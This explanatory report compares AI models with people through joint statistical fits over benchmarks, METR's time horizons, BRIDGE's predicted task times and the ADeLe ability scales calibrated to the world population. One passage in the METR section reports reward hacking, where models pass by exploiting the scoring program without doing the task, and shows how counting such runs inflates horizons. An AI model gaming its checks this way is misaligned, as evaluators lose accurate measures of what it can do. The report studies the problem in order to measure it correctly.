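| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with the skilled generalist | Close to passing every human group |
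| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Below people | Below people |

(WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, including biological and chemical ones.)

The researchers also extended the recent trend on each axis except the last. In the six-run solution, models would reach the level of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and that of top performers by mid-2028. In agentic capabilities, they would pass the committee of experts by mid-2027. These are middle estimates, and the 95% intervals extend several years further. The dates assume that progress continues at the rate of the most recent 18 months.

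### Which results come from the data

The data support using more than one axis. In estimates of how well each version would predict an unseen score, the four-axis version beat the single-axis one by about 1,000 units of log probability, with a standard error of 33. Most of that improvement came from the additional axes, since removing the two added assumptions from the four-axis version made it only about 107 units worse. Three axes with both assumptions also did worse than four.

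Adding only the order of the human groups didn't improve the predictions, which is unsurprising because the order mainly concerns tests that the groups never took. The order rules out the error that put the average human above the experts, but it is an assumption, and the scores provide little evidence for or against it.

The finding that experts still lead in fluid intelligence depends heavily on that assumption. The researchers have no scores for domain experts on any of the three benchmarks that define the axis. Experts rank at least as high as skilled generalists on it because the assumed order requires it, and their exact position comes from tests that depend only partly on fluid intelligence. The projection that models will reach domain experts in spring 2027 therefore refers to a level that nobody has measured. It may also be wrong to assume that experts do better, since ARC Prize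 found no clear link between performance on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and participants' professional or technical experience.

The average human has direct scores on those benchmarks. The researchers entered 77% for ARC-AGI and 60% for ARC-AGI-2. The best models now score well above both figures, which supports the six-run solution over the one that places them below the average human. On VPCT, however, the human score is 99.9%, from three volunteers. No model can do noticeably better than that, and it probably pulls the human estimate upward. With a slope of 1, a score of 99.9% puts a test-taker 6.9 units above a benchmark's difficulty, compared with 1.2 units for 77%.

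Both solutions describe the scores equally well, and which one a run reaches can depend on where it starts. So the fact that six of the ten runs reached the first solution doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of being right.

The human positions on the agentic axis are the least well supported. None of the three benchmarks that define the axis has a human score in the data. The average human has no scores on computer tasks, and the skilled generalist has only one, the 72.4% that computer science students reached on OSWorld. On average, the human groups are 2.71 units lower on this axis in the four-run solution than in the other, so the same models can look level with a skilled generalist or close to passing everyone, depending on the solution.

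The scientific axis is the most stable, and its raw scores agree with the fit. The best model scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81.2% for experts, and 80.9% on the chemistry part of WMDP, compared with 43.3% for experts. But the fit puts every model released since 2023 above all the human groups. That ranking can't be right for everything the axis is supposed to cover, because o4-mini solved 22% of the questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition, while the human teams together solved 35%. The researchers explain the ranking by saying that the science benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.

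People rank above the best models on the axis for older question-answering tests only because data are missing. Nobody has run the tests that define this axis on a model released after mid-2024, and many of the earlier models already scored around 90% on them.

An axis estimated mostly from AI models may also measure something that people don't have. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a public leaderboard and found that the abilities standard methods extract from such scores are often proxies for model size. Size predicts a language model's scores so well that it can dominate the result. Human populations have no equivalent of model size, so a person's position on such an axis would be hard to interpret, even with plenty of scores.

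The "average human" is also a composite of crowd workers on MMLU, nine volunteers on SimpleBench and three on VPCT, and no real person may have that combination of abilities. Each human group enters the table as a single test-taker, so the fit can't be used to estimate how much people within a group differ. A model above the average human in this analysis has beaten a set of average scores, but its percentile among adults is unknown.

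Better human data would help more than refining the statistics further. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab asks for experts to take easy and medium tests and for average people to take hard ones. Giving ARC-AGI-2 to a few dozen scientists and a few dozen randomly chosen adults would show whether experts are better at such puzzles.

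## Measuring difficulty by how long people take

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by timing skilled people on it. Its main figure for a model is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Timing people gives every task a human measure of difficulty, which the joint statistical models lacked, but it doesn't show where a model ranks among people.

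### How METR times people

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to 30 hours:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
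| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR hired professionals to do the longer tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Its own employees did the 66 shortest tasks in a special web app, because the usual setup adds several seconds or more to each measurement.

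The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful workers' times. If one worker takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted models' success better than the ordinary average, which a few very slow workers can raise a lot.

Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out of the calculation, though only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks counted as successful. They did so because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged workers to give up early and move on to a task that would earn them more. But if half the workers fail a task and the other half finish in four hours, METR counts it as a four-hour task, just as if everyone had finished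 in four hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because workers often failed more than half of those.

Some task lengths don't come from timing people. Seven research tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for about that long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current set have no usable measured time, so METR uses a length supplied by an expert instead.

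The times also depend on how well the workers know the project. When METR gave contractors a few problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took an employee five minutes and a contractor 93. Models failed it in all 30 attempts, which is surprising for a five-minute task but much less so for a 93-minute one. METR measures its horizons in contractors' time, so if the same ratios held for long tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project.

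### From task times to a horizon

METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β is the slope, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. This is the IRT formula without a guessing floor, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The difficulty comes from the human times, which leaves only h and β to estimate for each model.

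Kwa and colleagues write the logarithm without stating its base, but METR's later work treats β as the effect of one doubling in task length, which means base 2. The average slope is about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by exp(0.6), or 1.8. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. To reach those odds, a task must be ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about one-fifth as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of about 2.4 hours at 80%:

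| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 92% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

This agrees with the original paper, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With natural logarithms and the same slope, the 80% horizon would have been only 1.2 hours.

The formula also gives this model a 99% horizon of under four minutes, but that number is little more than a guess. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

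A different curve would give different answers. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers the possibility that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its chance of success would then halve with every additional h of task length:

P = 2^(−t/h)

With this curve, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success implies a horizon of 3.9 hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, a smaller gap than METR found.

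A model can reliably succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time people take therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a model.

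### The latest horizons

The original paper gave GPT-2 (2019) a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a version with more tasks, in January. It gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

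In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that the error bars on time horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for models as strong as Opus 4.5. If a model's measured horizon is 12 hours, its true horizon could easily be 6 or 24. Many of these errors affect all models alike, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon, so the growth rate is more certain than any single value.

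METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Finding a model's 50% horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time, and the set has too few tasks long enough for this. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, and many of the people fail. METR also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. Suppose a model honestly completes 45% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, cheats on 15% and fails the remaining 40%. With a slope of 0.6, these results imply three different horizons:

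| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 12.8 hours |
| Leave them out | 53% | 9.2 hours |
| Count them as failures | 45% | 6.3 hours |

In a further METR update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so a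 week-long horizon is probably based less on timing people than the earlier values were.

The update also included two tests of judgment, whose results can't be placed on a scale of hours. Models designed evaluations for METR employees, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 to 30 minutes looks like the same gain as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for models, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

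How METR times people may explain part of this. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, workers often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 12-minute task could therefore involve little more actual work than a 5-minute one.

The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between difficulty and time may not hold for tasks longer than the current ones. Difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly with time for those tasks, and a chart that assumes a straight line wouldn't show the change.

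### Horizons for other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from about 50 to somewhat over 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

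These values are rougher than the software values. Few of the benchmarks had measured human times for every task, and METR had only an overall score per model for several of them. An overall score can't determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where METR could check this assumption, the true slope was much higher, and assuming 0.6 made horizons seem to grow faster than they had.

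A horizon is meaningful only if models do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied their odds of failure by less than 1.28. Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last 1 and 45 minutes, the model's slope is about 0.15.

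METR also advises against horizons based on price. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to how much the job paid.

These two cases are weaker evidence against using human time to measure difficulty than they first appear, because neither benchmark measured how long people took. A person can skip through a long video to find the answer, and a client may pay a lot for a quick job. GPQA Diamond is a better test because it recorded how long people took to answer its questions. On that benchmark, the link between human time and model success disappeared as the best models approached the top score. Nguyen and Fithian also cite research by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted model success poorly across a broad range of work tasks. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, models were also no less successful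 on the projects that took people longer.

Human time is therefore a good measure of difficulty for self-contained software tasks, but researchers must recheck it for each new kind of work. Even within software, the tasks that models can complete can be much shorter in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with internal OpenAI data. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR's results can still be correct for its own tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length.

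### Predicting human times from models' results

Timing skilled people is slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* works in the opposite direction and predicts human times from the successes and failures of models. Its researchers collected results for many models on five sets of tasks, including METR's. They fitted an IRT formula to these results, which gave every task a difficulty b. For METR's tasks they then compared b with the known human times and found a nearly straight line:

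log(human time) = slope × b + constant

Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time people take by about 2.26. If a task with b = 0 takes ten minutes, one with b = 3 should take just under two hours. The same line converts any other task's difficulty into a human time, provided enough models have attempted the task.

On METR's tasks the line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). The relationship between human and model difficulty was much weaker in the exam studies, probably partly because most exam questions take a few minutes at most, while METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours. Even with an R² of 0.81, predictions for single tasks can be far off. If the standard deviation of the human times is four doublings, the typical error is a factor of more than three in either direction.

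Predictions for other benchmarks are the more demanding test:

| Benchmark | Available human times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | Annotators' estimates in four broad ranges | Predicted times rise from each range to the next |
| Cybench (computer security puzzles) | Time of the first human solution | R² = 0.45; 92.3% of predictions between half and twice the recorded time |
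| GDPval (professional work) | About seven hours on average | Most common predictions are 4 to 15 minutes |

BRIDGE did better on the first two than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which estimated the times from descriptions of the tasks. On Cybench, BRIDGE kept only puzzles that at least one model had solved, because it couldn't reliably estimate the difficulty of the others. The method therefore can't give times for tasks that no model can solve. The recorded times also come from the first people to solve each puzzle, who are faster than typical skilled workers.

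BRIDGE's predictions for GDPval look badly wrong. BRIDGE describes them as consistent with tasks of moderate scope, but OpenAI's average of seven hours is 28 times the upper end of the most common predicted range, which is 15 minutes. Lenient grading may account for some of the gap, because BRIDGE estimates a low difficulty, and therefore a short human time, for tasks that models pass easily. Gemini 3 Pro judged the work without seeing an expert's version, and a score of four out of five counted as success. This kind of work may also be easier for models than software tasks that take people equally long.

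BRIDGE would make the opposite error with analog clocks. Models often misread them, so it would overestimate how long people take to read one, which is only seconds. Its predictions are reliable only where the same tasks are hard for both people and models.

According to *BRIDGE*, the length of task that the best models can solve half the time doubles about every six months. The best models of 2025 reached roughly two hours. These results are close to METR's but only partly independent of them, because *BRIDGE* uses METR's tasks and human times to convert difficulty into hours.

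### Why a horizon is not a percentile

METR measures how long a task takes a skilled worker who can do it. Most adults couldn't write the eight-hour trading program in any amount of time, so the median adult has no completion time for it. Including these adults in the study wouldn't change the task's length, because METR leaves out failed attempts. If 100 randomly chosen adults tried it, it would count as an eight-hour task whether all of them finished in eight hours or one did and 99 failed.

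Similar horizons can therefore correspond to very different positions among people. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes on software tasks, and its first version completed 23% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original set. Someone who can't program would probably complete fewer, so GPT-4 was plausibly above the median adult on these tasks in 2023. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nearly every adult can make coffee, so the model is below the median adult at this task.

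Researchers could connect horizons with percentiles by measuring people's horizons too. They would give a random sample of adults the same tasks as the models and fit the same curve to each person's successes and failures. A model's percentile would be the share of people with a shorter horizon. This would be expensive, because 40 tasks averaging four hours would take each skilled participant 160 hours. Many other participants would fail nearly every task, so they would rank near the bottom, but their horizons would be imprecise.

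METR has made a rough version of this calculation for its workers as a group and found a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. o3 passed that figure in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, mainly because the pay scheme rewarded workers for giving up. Even a fair figure would describe professionals in software and related fields. The median adult's horizon would be much lower.

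*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model with human reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. The human-relative horizon is the task length up to which the model succeeds at least as often as people do. Suppose people complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 completes 86%, 65% and 23%, so its human-relative horizon is one hour. A model with the same slope and a 50% horizon of 12 hours completes 97%, 90% and 59%. It does better than people at every length, so its human-relative horizon is longer than any task in the set. This measure can rise very steeply once models come close to human reliability, and the post reports that it grows much faster than METR's horizons.

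This comparison accounts for human failures, but its result still depends on which people are tested. With a random sample of adults, it would show whether a model succeeds more often than the average adult at each task length. It wouldn't give the model's percentile, because a group's success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread among its members.

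## Measuring difficulty by the share of people who succeed

METR leaves out people who fail a task, so its measure can't separate a slow task that anyone can do from one that few people can do at all. The share of people who succeed makes that distinction. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates questions on scales whose designers intended each level to correspond to such a share. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and Nature published the final version by Zhou and colleagues (2026). Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to work out what the levels mean for the world's population.

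### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people think. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs to answer. Volume has its own scale because getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, though it requires no more mathematics. Each question also has an unguessability value, the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

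A rubric describes each scale's levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level. GPT-4o uses the rubric to assign each question a level. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which gave about 290,000 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the settled ones at 0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. The researchers had agreed with each other at 0.83 before the meeting. GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics much as their designers do, but this check doesn't measure how many people can solve a question.

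### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. When they measure natural science, for example, they exclude a question rated 3 in natural science and 4 in logic, because a model might fail it for lack of logic. They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

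The 18 abilities form the model's profile. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the profile predicts failure because the model's second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

Each profile uses only one model's answers, so testing new models doesn't change it, whereas the joint statistical models change whenever someone adds data. A profile also depends less on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and its ability would still be 4.3.

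Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models released by early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding. The result for social understanding rests on only about 300 questions. The profiles also help explain why studies reach different conclusions about whether models can reason. According to *ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft Research, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the tests demand very different levels of ability.

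### How well the ratings predict success

For each AI model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and its unguessability. They measured the program's performance with AUROC, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

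| What the program had not seen in training | Average over 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 | Fine-tuned language model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Any question from the same task | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Any question from the same benchmark | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The last column gives results for another method, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions. The two methods predict equally well on familiar kinds of question, but the ratings predict better on new kinds. Predictions for o1 are weaker on new benchmarks, partly because the collection has few questions hard enough for o1 to fail.

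Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This figure is probably the preprint's AUROC for familiar tasks, which is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama, rather than the percentage of correct predictions. The AUROC for new tasks is slightly lower, at 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama.

Good predictions don't prove that the scales measure what their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that atypicality, volume and unguessability alone, none of which is an ability, predicted success fairly well. Good predictions also don't show that the levels match how many people succeed, because no human answers went into them.

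### What a level means in people

The preprint describes the link between levels and people in two ways. As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question of level l. More formally, a random group of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who solves it. Romero and colleagues use a third definition. The three give different shares:

| Level | Rule of thumb | Group of 10^l with a 95% chance of a solver | Romero and colleagues, with base 10 |
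|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 334 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The median person can solve a typical level-1 question under the first definition but not under the other two.

Some of the preprint's examples don't match the success rates its levels imply. In one well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 in understanding other minds, which would mean that at most one person in 1,000 can solve it. Most children can solve it by about age five. The rubric may describe the kind of thinking involved reasonably well, but the level is clearly wrong as an estimate of how many people succeed.

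### The world-population scale

Romero and colleagues want to fix this by tying the levels to actual success rates. They define the level of an item as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would solve it, and B is the base, the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. (Their formula for the original scale has an extra half level, which nearly reproduces the middle column of the table above.) An item that everyone solves has level 0.

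| Share of people who solve the item | Level with B = 10 | Level with B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

In the IRT formula without a guessing floor, the median person has a 50% chance on an item that half the population solves. The median person's ability is therefore 0.30 with B = 10 and 0.50 with B = 4, close to the bottom of a scale that runs to 5 and beyond. The lower half of the population falls between 0 and that point. The scale spreads out the people and models far above the median, but a small error in a level near the bottom can determine whether a model is rated above or below the median.

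The base B affects how far above the median a model seems to be. A model that solves half of the one-in-a-thousand items is 2.7 levels above the median person if B is 10 and 4.5 levels above if B is 4, with the same answers. If everyone knows the base, this is a harmless change of units, like switching from miles to kilometers. The base matters more when a rubric sets the level, because the base then determines what share of people that level represents. Llama's level of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge corresponds to questions that about one person in 20,000 can solve if B is 10, but about one in 390 if B is 4.

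The share of people who succeed also can't be read as a percentile. In the earlier worked example, one person in ten solved an item of difficulty 2, which puts the item at level 1 with B = 10. A model that solved half of such items was at the 98th percentile, not the 90th, because some of the people who solve any one item are less able than the model but got lucky.

### From five tests to the whole world

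Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started from five existing sets of results:

| Source | Text-only questions | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 64 | 15-year-olds at school in 57 countries |
| TIMSS | 300 | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 |
| ICAR, a free test of reasoning | 25 | Mainly two online samples of about 97,000 and 145,000 people |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 13, in two minutes | 168,415 people in Britain, mostly aged 40 to 69 |
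| ReliabilityBench | 401 | 189 residents of the US and the UK |

Half of the questions come from ReliabilityBench, whose sample is the smallest and one of the least international. None of the five samples represents adults in poor countries who had little schooling, although they make up much of the world's population.

Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how likely a random person anywhere in the world is to answer a question correctly. Each model read the question, a description of a sample of people who had tried it, and the sample's success rate. In one example, the sample was PISA pupils, 19% of whom could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers instructed the models to consider schooling, age, health, forgetting and differences between countries. The study used five models and up to 27 wordings of the instructions per question.

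The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so its median is lower than the adult median. Suppose 55% of people aged 15 or over can solve a question and no younger child can. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, so only 41% of all people can solve it. The question is therefore too hard for the median human, even though the median adult can solve it.

### Checking the estimates on subgroups

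There is nothing to check the world estimates against, so Romero and colleagues tested whether the models could extrapolate from part of a sample to the whole. They gave a model the success rate of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. For two of the tests, they also report how accurate the estimate would be if the group's rate were used unchanged.

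| Test | Average error of the five models | Average error with the group's rate unchanged | Correlation with true rates, models | Correlation with true rates, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | Not reported | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

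The models' adjustments helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, where the groups are countries, only two of the five models had a smaller error than the unchanged rate, and all five had a lower correlation. The comparison is a little uneven because Romero and colleagues averaged the unchanged rates country by country. Still, going from one country to many is the closest of these tests to going from a sample to the world, and here the language models improved the estimates little or made them worse.

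The models did best with countries such as the United States, England and Australia, where the correlation was about 0.59, compared with about 0.02 for a second group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method becomes predictably less reliable with cultural distance, rather than failing at random. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so a method that works best in those countries is poorly suited to estimating a world median.

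The five models also give different estimates of the world's success rates. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the sample's success rates by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. If both models adjust downward, a question that 70% of the sample solved would have a world success rate of 53% according to DeepSeek v3.1 and 36% according to Grok 3, so the median human could solve it by the first estimate but not the second. On ReliabilityBench, four models' estimates had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.28 with the human results they started from. It is plausible that a smaller share of people would succeed worldwide, but not that the questions' order of difficulty would change so much.

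As an earlier section showed, models are only moderately good at predicting which questions people find hard. The task here is easier because they start from a measured success rate. They are therefore useful for small corrections within a tested population, but the world estimates for people unlike anyone in the samples are closer to informed guesses.

### A separate base for each ability

Romero and colleagues then compared the questions' ADeLe levels with their estimated world success rates. For each group of scales, they fitted a straight line to the average difficulty at each level. The slope m gives the base, B = 10^m. If the original levels had been right, every base would have been about 10.

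| Scale | Fitted base | Share who solve level-4 questions, from the base alone | Same share, from the whole fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 89,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 59 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 27 |
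| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 71 |

The shares follow from the published slopes and starting points. The last two columns differ because the formula L = −log_B(p) assumes that the fitted lines start at zero, and they don't. The line for spatial reasoning is nearly flat but high, so it implies that only about 3% of people can solve even a level-1 question. A few questions with estimates close to zero could cause this, since the logarithms of those estimates are very large in magnitude.

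Each line is also fitted to at most five points. For atypicality, which the table omits, the line explains only 12% of the variation. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, so questions at higher levels seem easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions. The bases are good evidence that the same level means different things on different scales, but they are too uncertain to use for converting a model's profile into shares of people.

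Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are made comparable, current models stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. They don't list the models' levels, so the size of the difference is unclear. The fitted bases support the result for reasoning and comprehension, where a high level corresponds to a fairly common human ability, but not clearly for attention. In the ADeLe results, models' attention abilities were typically around levels 3 to 4, which the fitted line equates with one person in 2,300 to one in 41,000. Llama's natural-science knowledge, at 4.3, corresponds to about one in 2,300. It would still be unsurprising if models stood highest in knowledge, because a person has time to study only a few subjects, while a language model trains on text about all of them.

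### What the scales leave out at either end

Both projects use only text. ADeLe's spatial scale covers written problems about space, and Romero and colleagues removed every question that needed a picture. This excludes many of the tasks at which people do best compared with models. About 90% of the people tested on ClockBench read its analog clocks correctly. If they were typical of humanity, the task would be at level 0.05 with B = 10. The best model in March 2026 misread half of the clocks. A model with abilities of 3 or 4 on every text scale can therefore be worse than the median person at a task the scales don't cover.

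The collection has very few good questions above level 5, so estimates of higher abilities come from extending the curve. Suppose a model answers 90% of level-3 questions and 75% of level-5 questions correctly. An S-shaped curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 7. If the model had instead answered 65% of the level-5 questions correctly, the curve would cross 50% at level 5.8. With B = 10, this ten-percentage-point difference changes the corresponding share of people by a factor of 16. Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, which keeps the curves from becoming too flat but adds no information about levels 6 or 7.

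Human data are also too sparse there. If one person in 100,000 can solve a question, a random sample of 100,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody who can. Average errors of a few percentage points, like those in the ICAR check, don't show that estimates are accurate for such questions. An error of three points hardly matters when half of people succeed, but it would turn a true share of 0.1% into 3.1% and lower the level from 3 to 1.5.

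Difficulty near the median is much cheaper to measure. Testing a random sample of 1,000 adults would show what share of all adults can solve such a question to within about three percentage points, or 0.03 levels with B = 10, and wouldn't require a language model's estimate.
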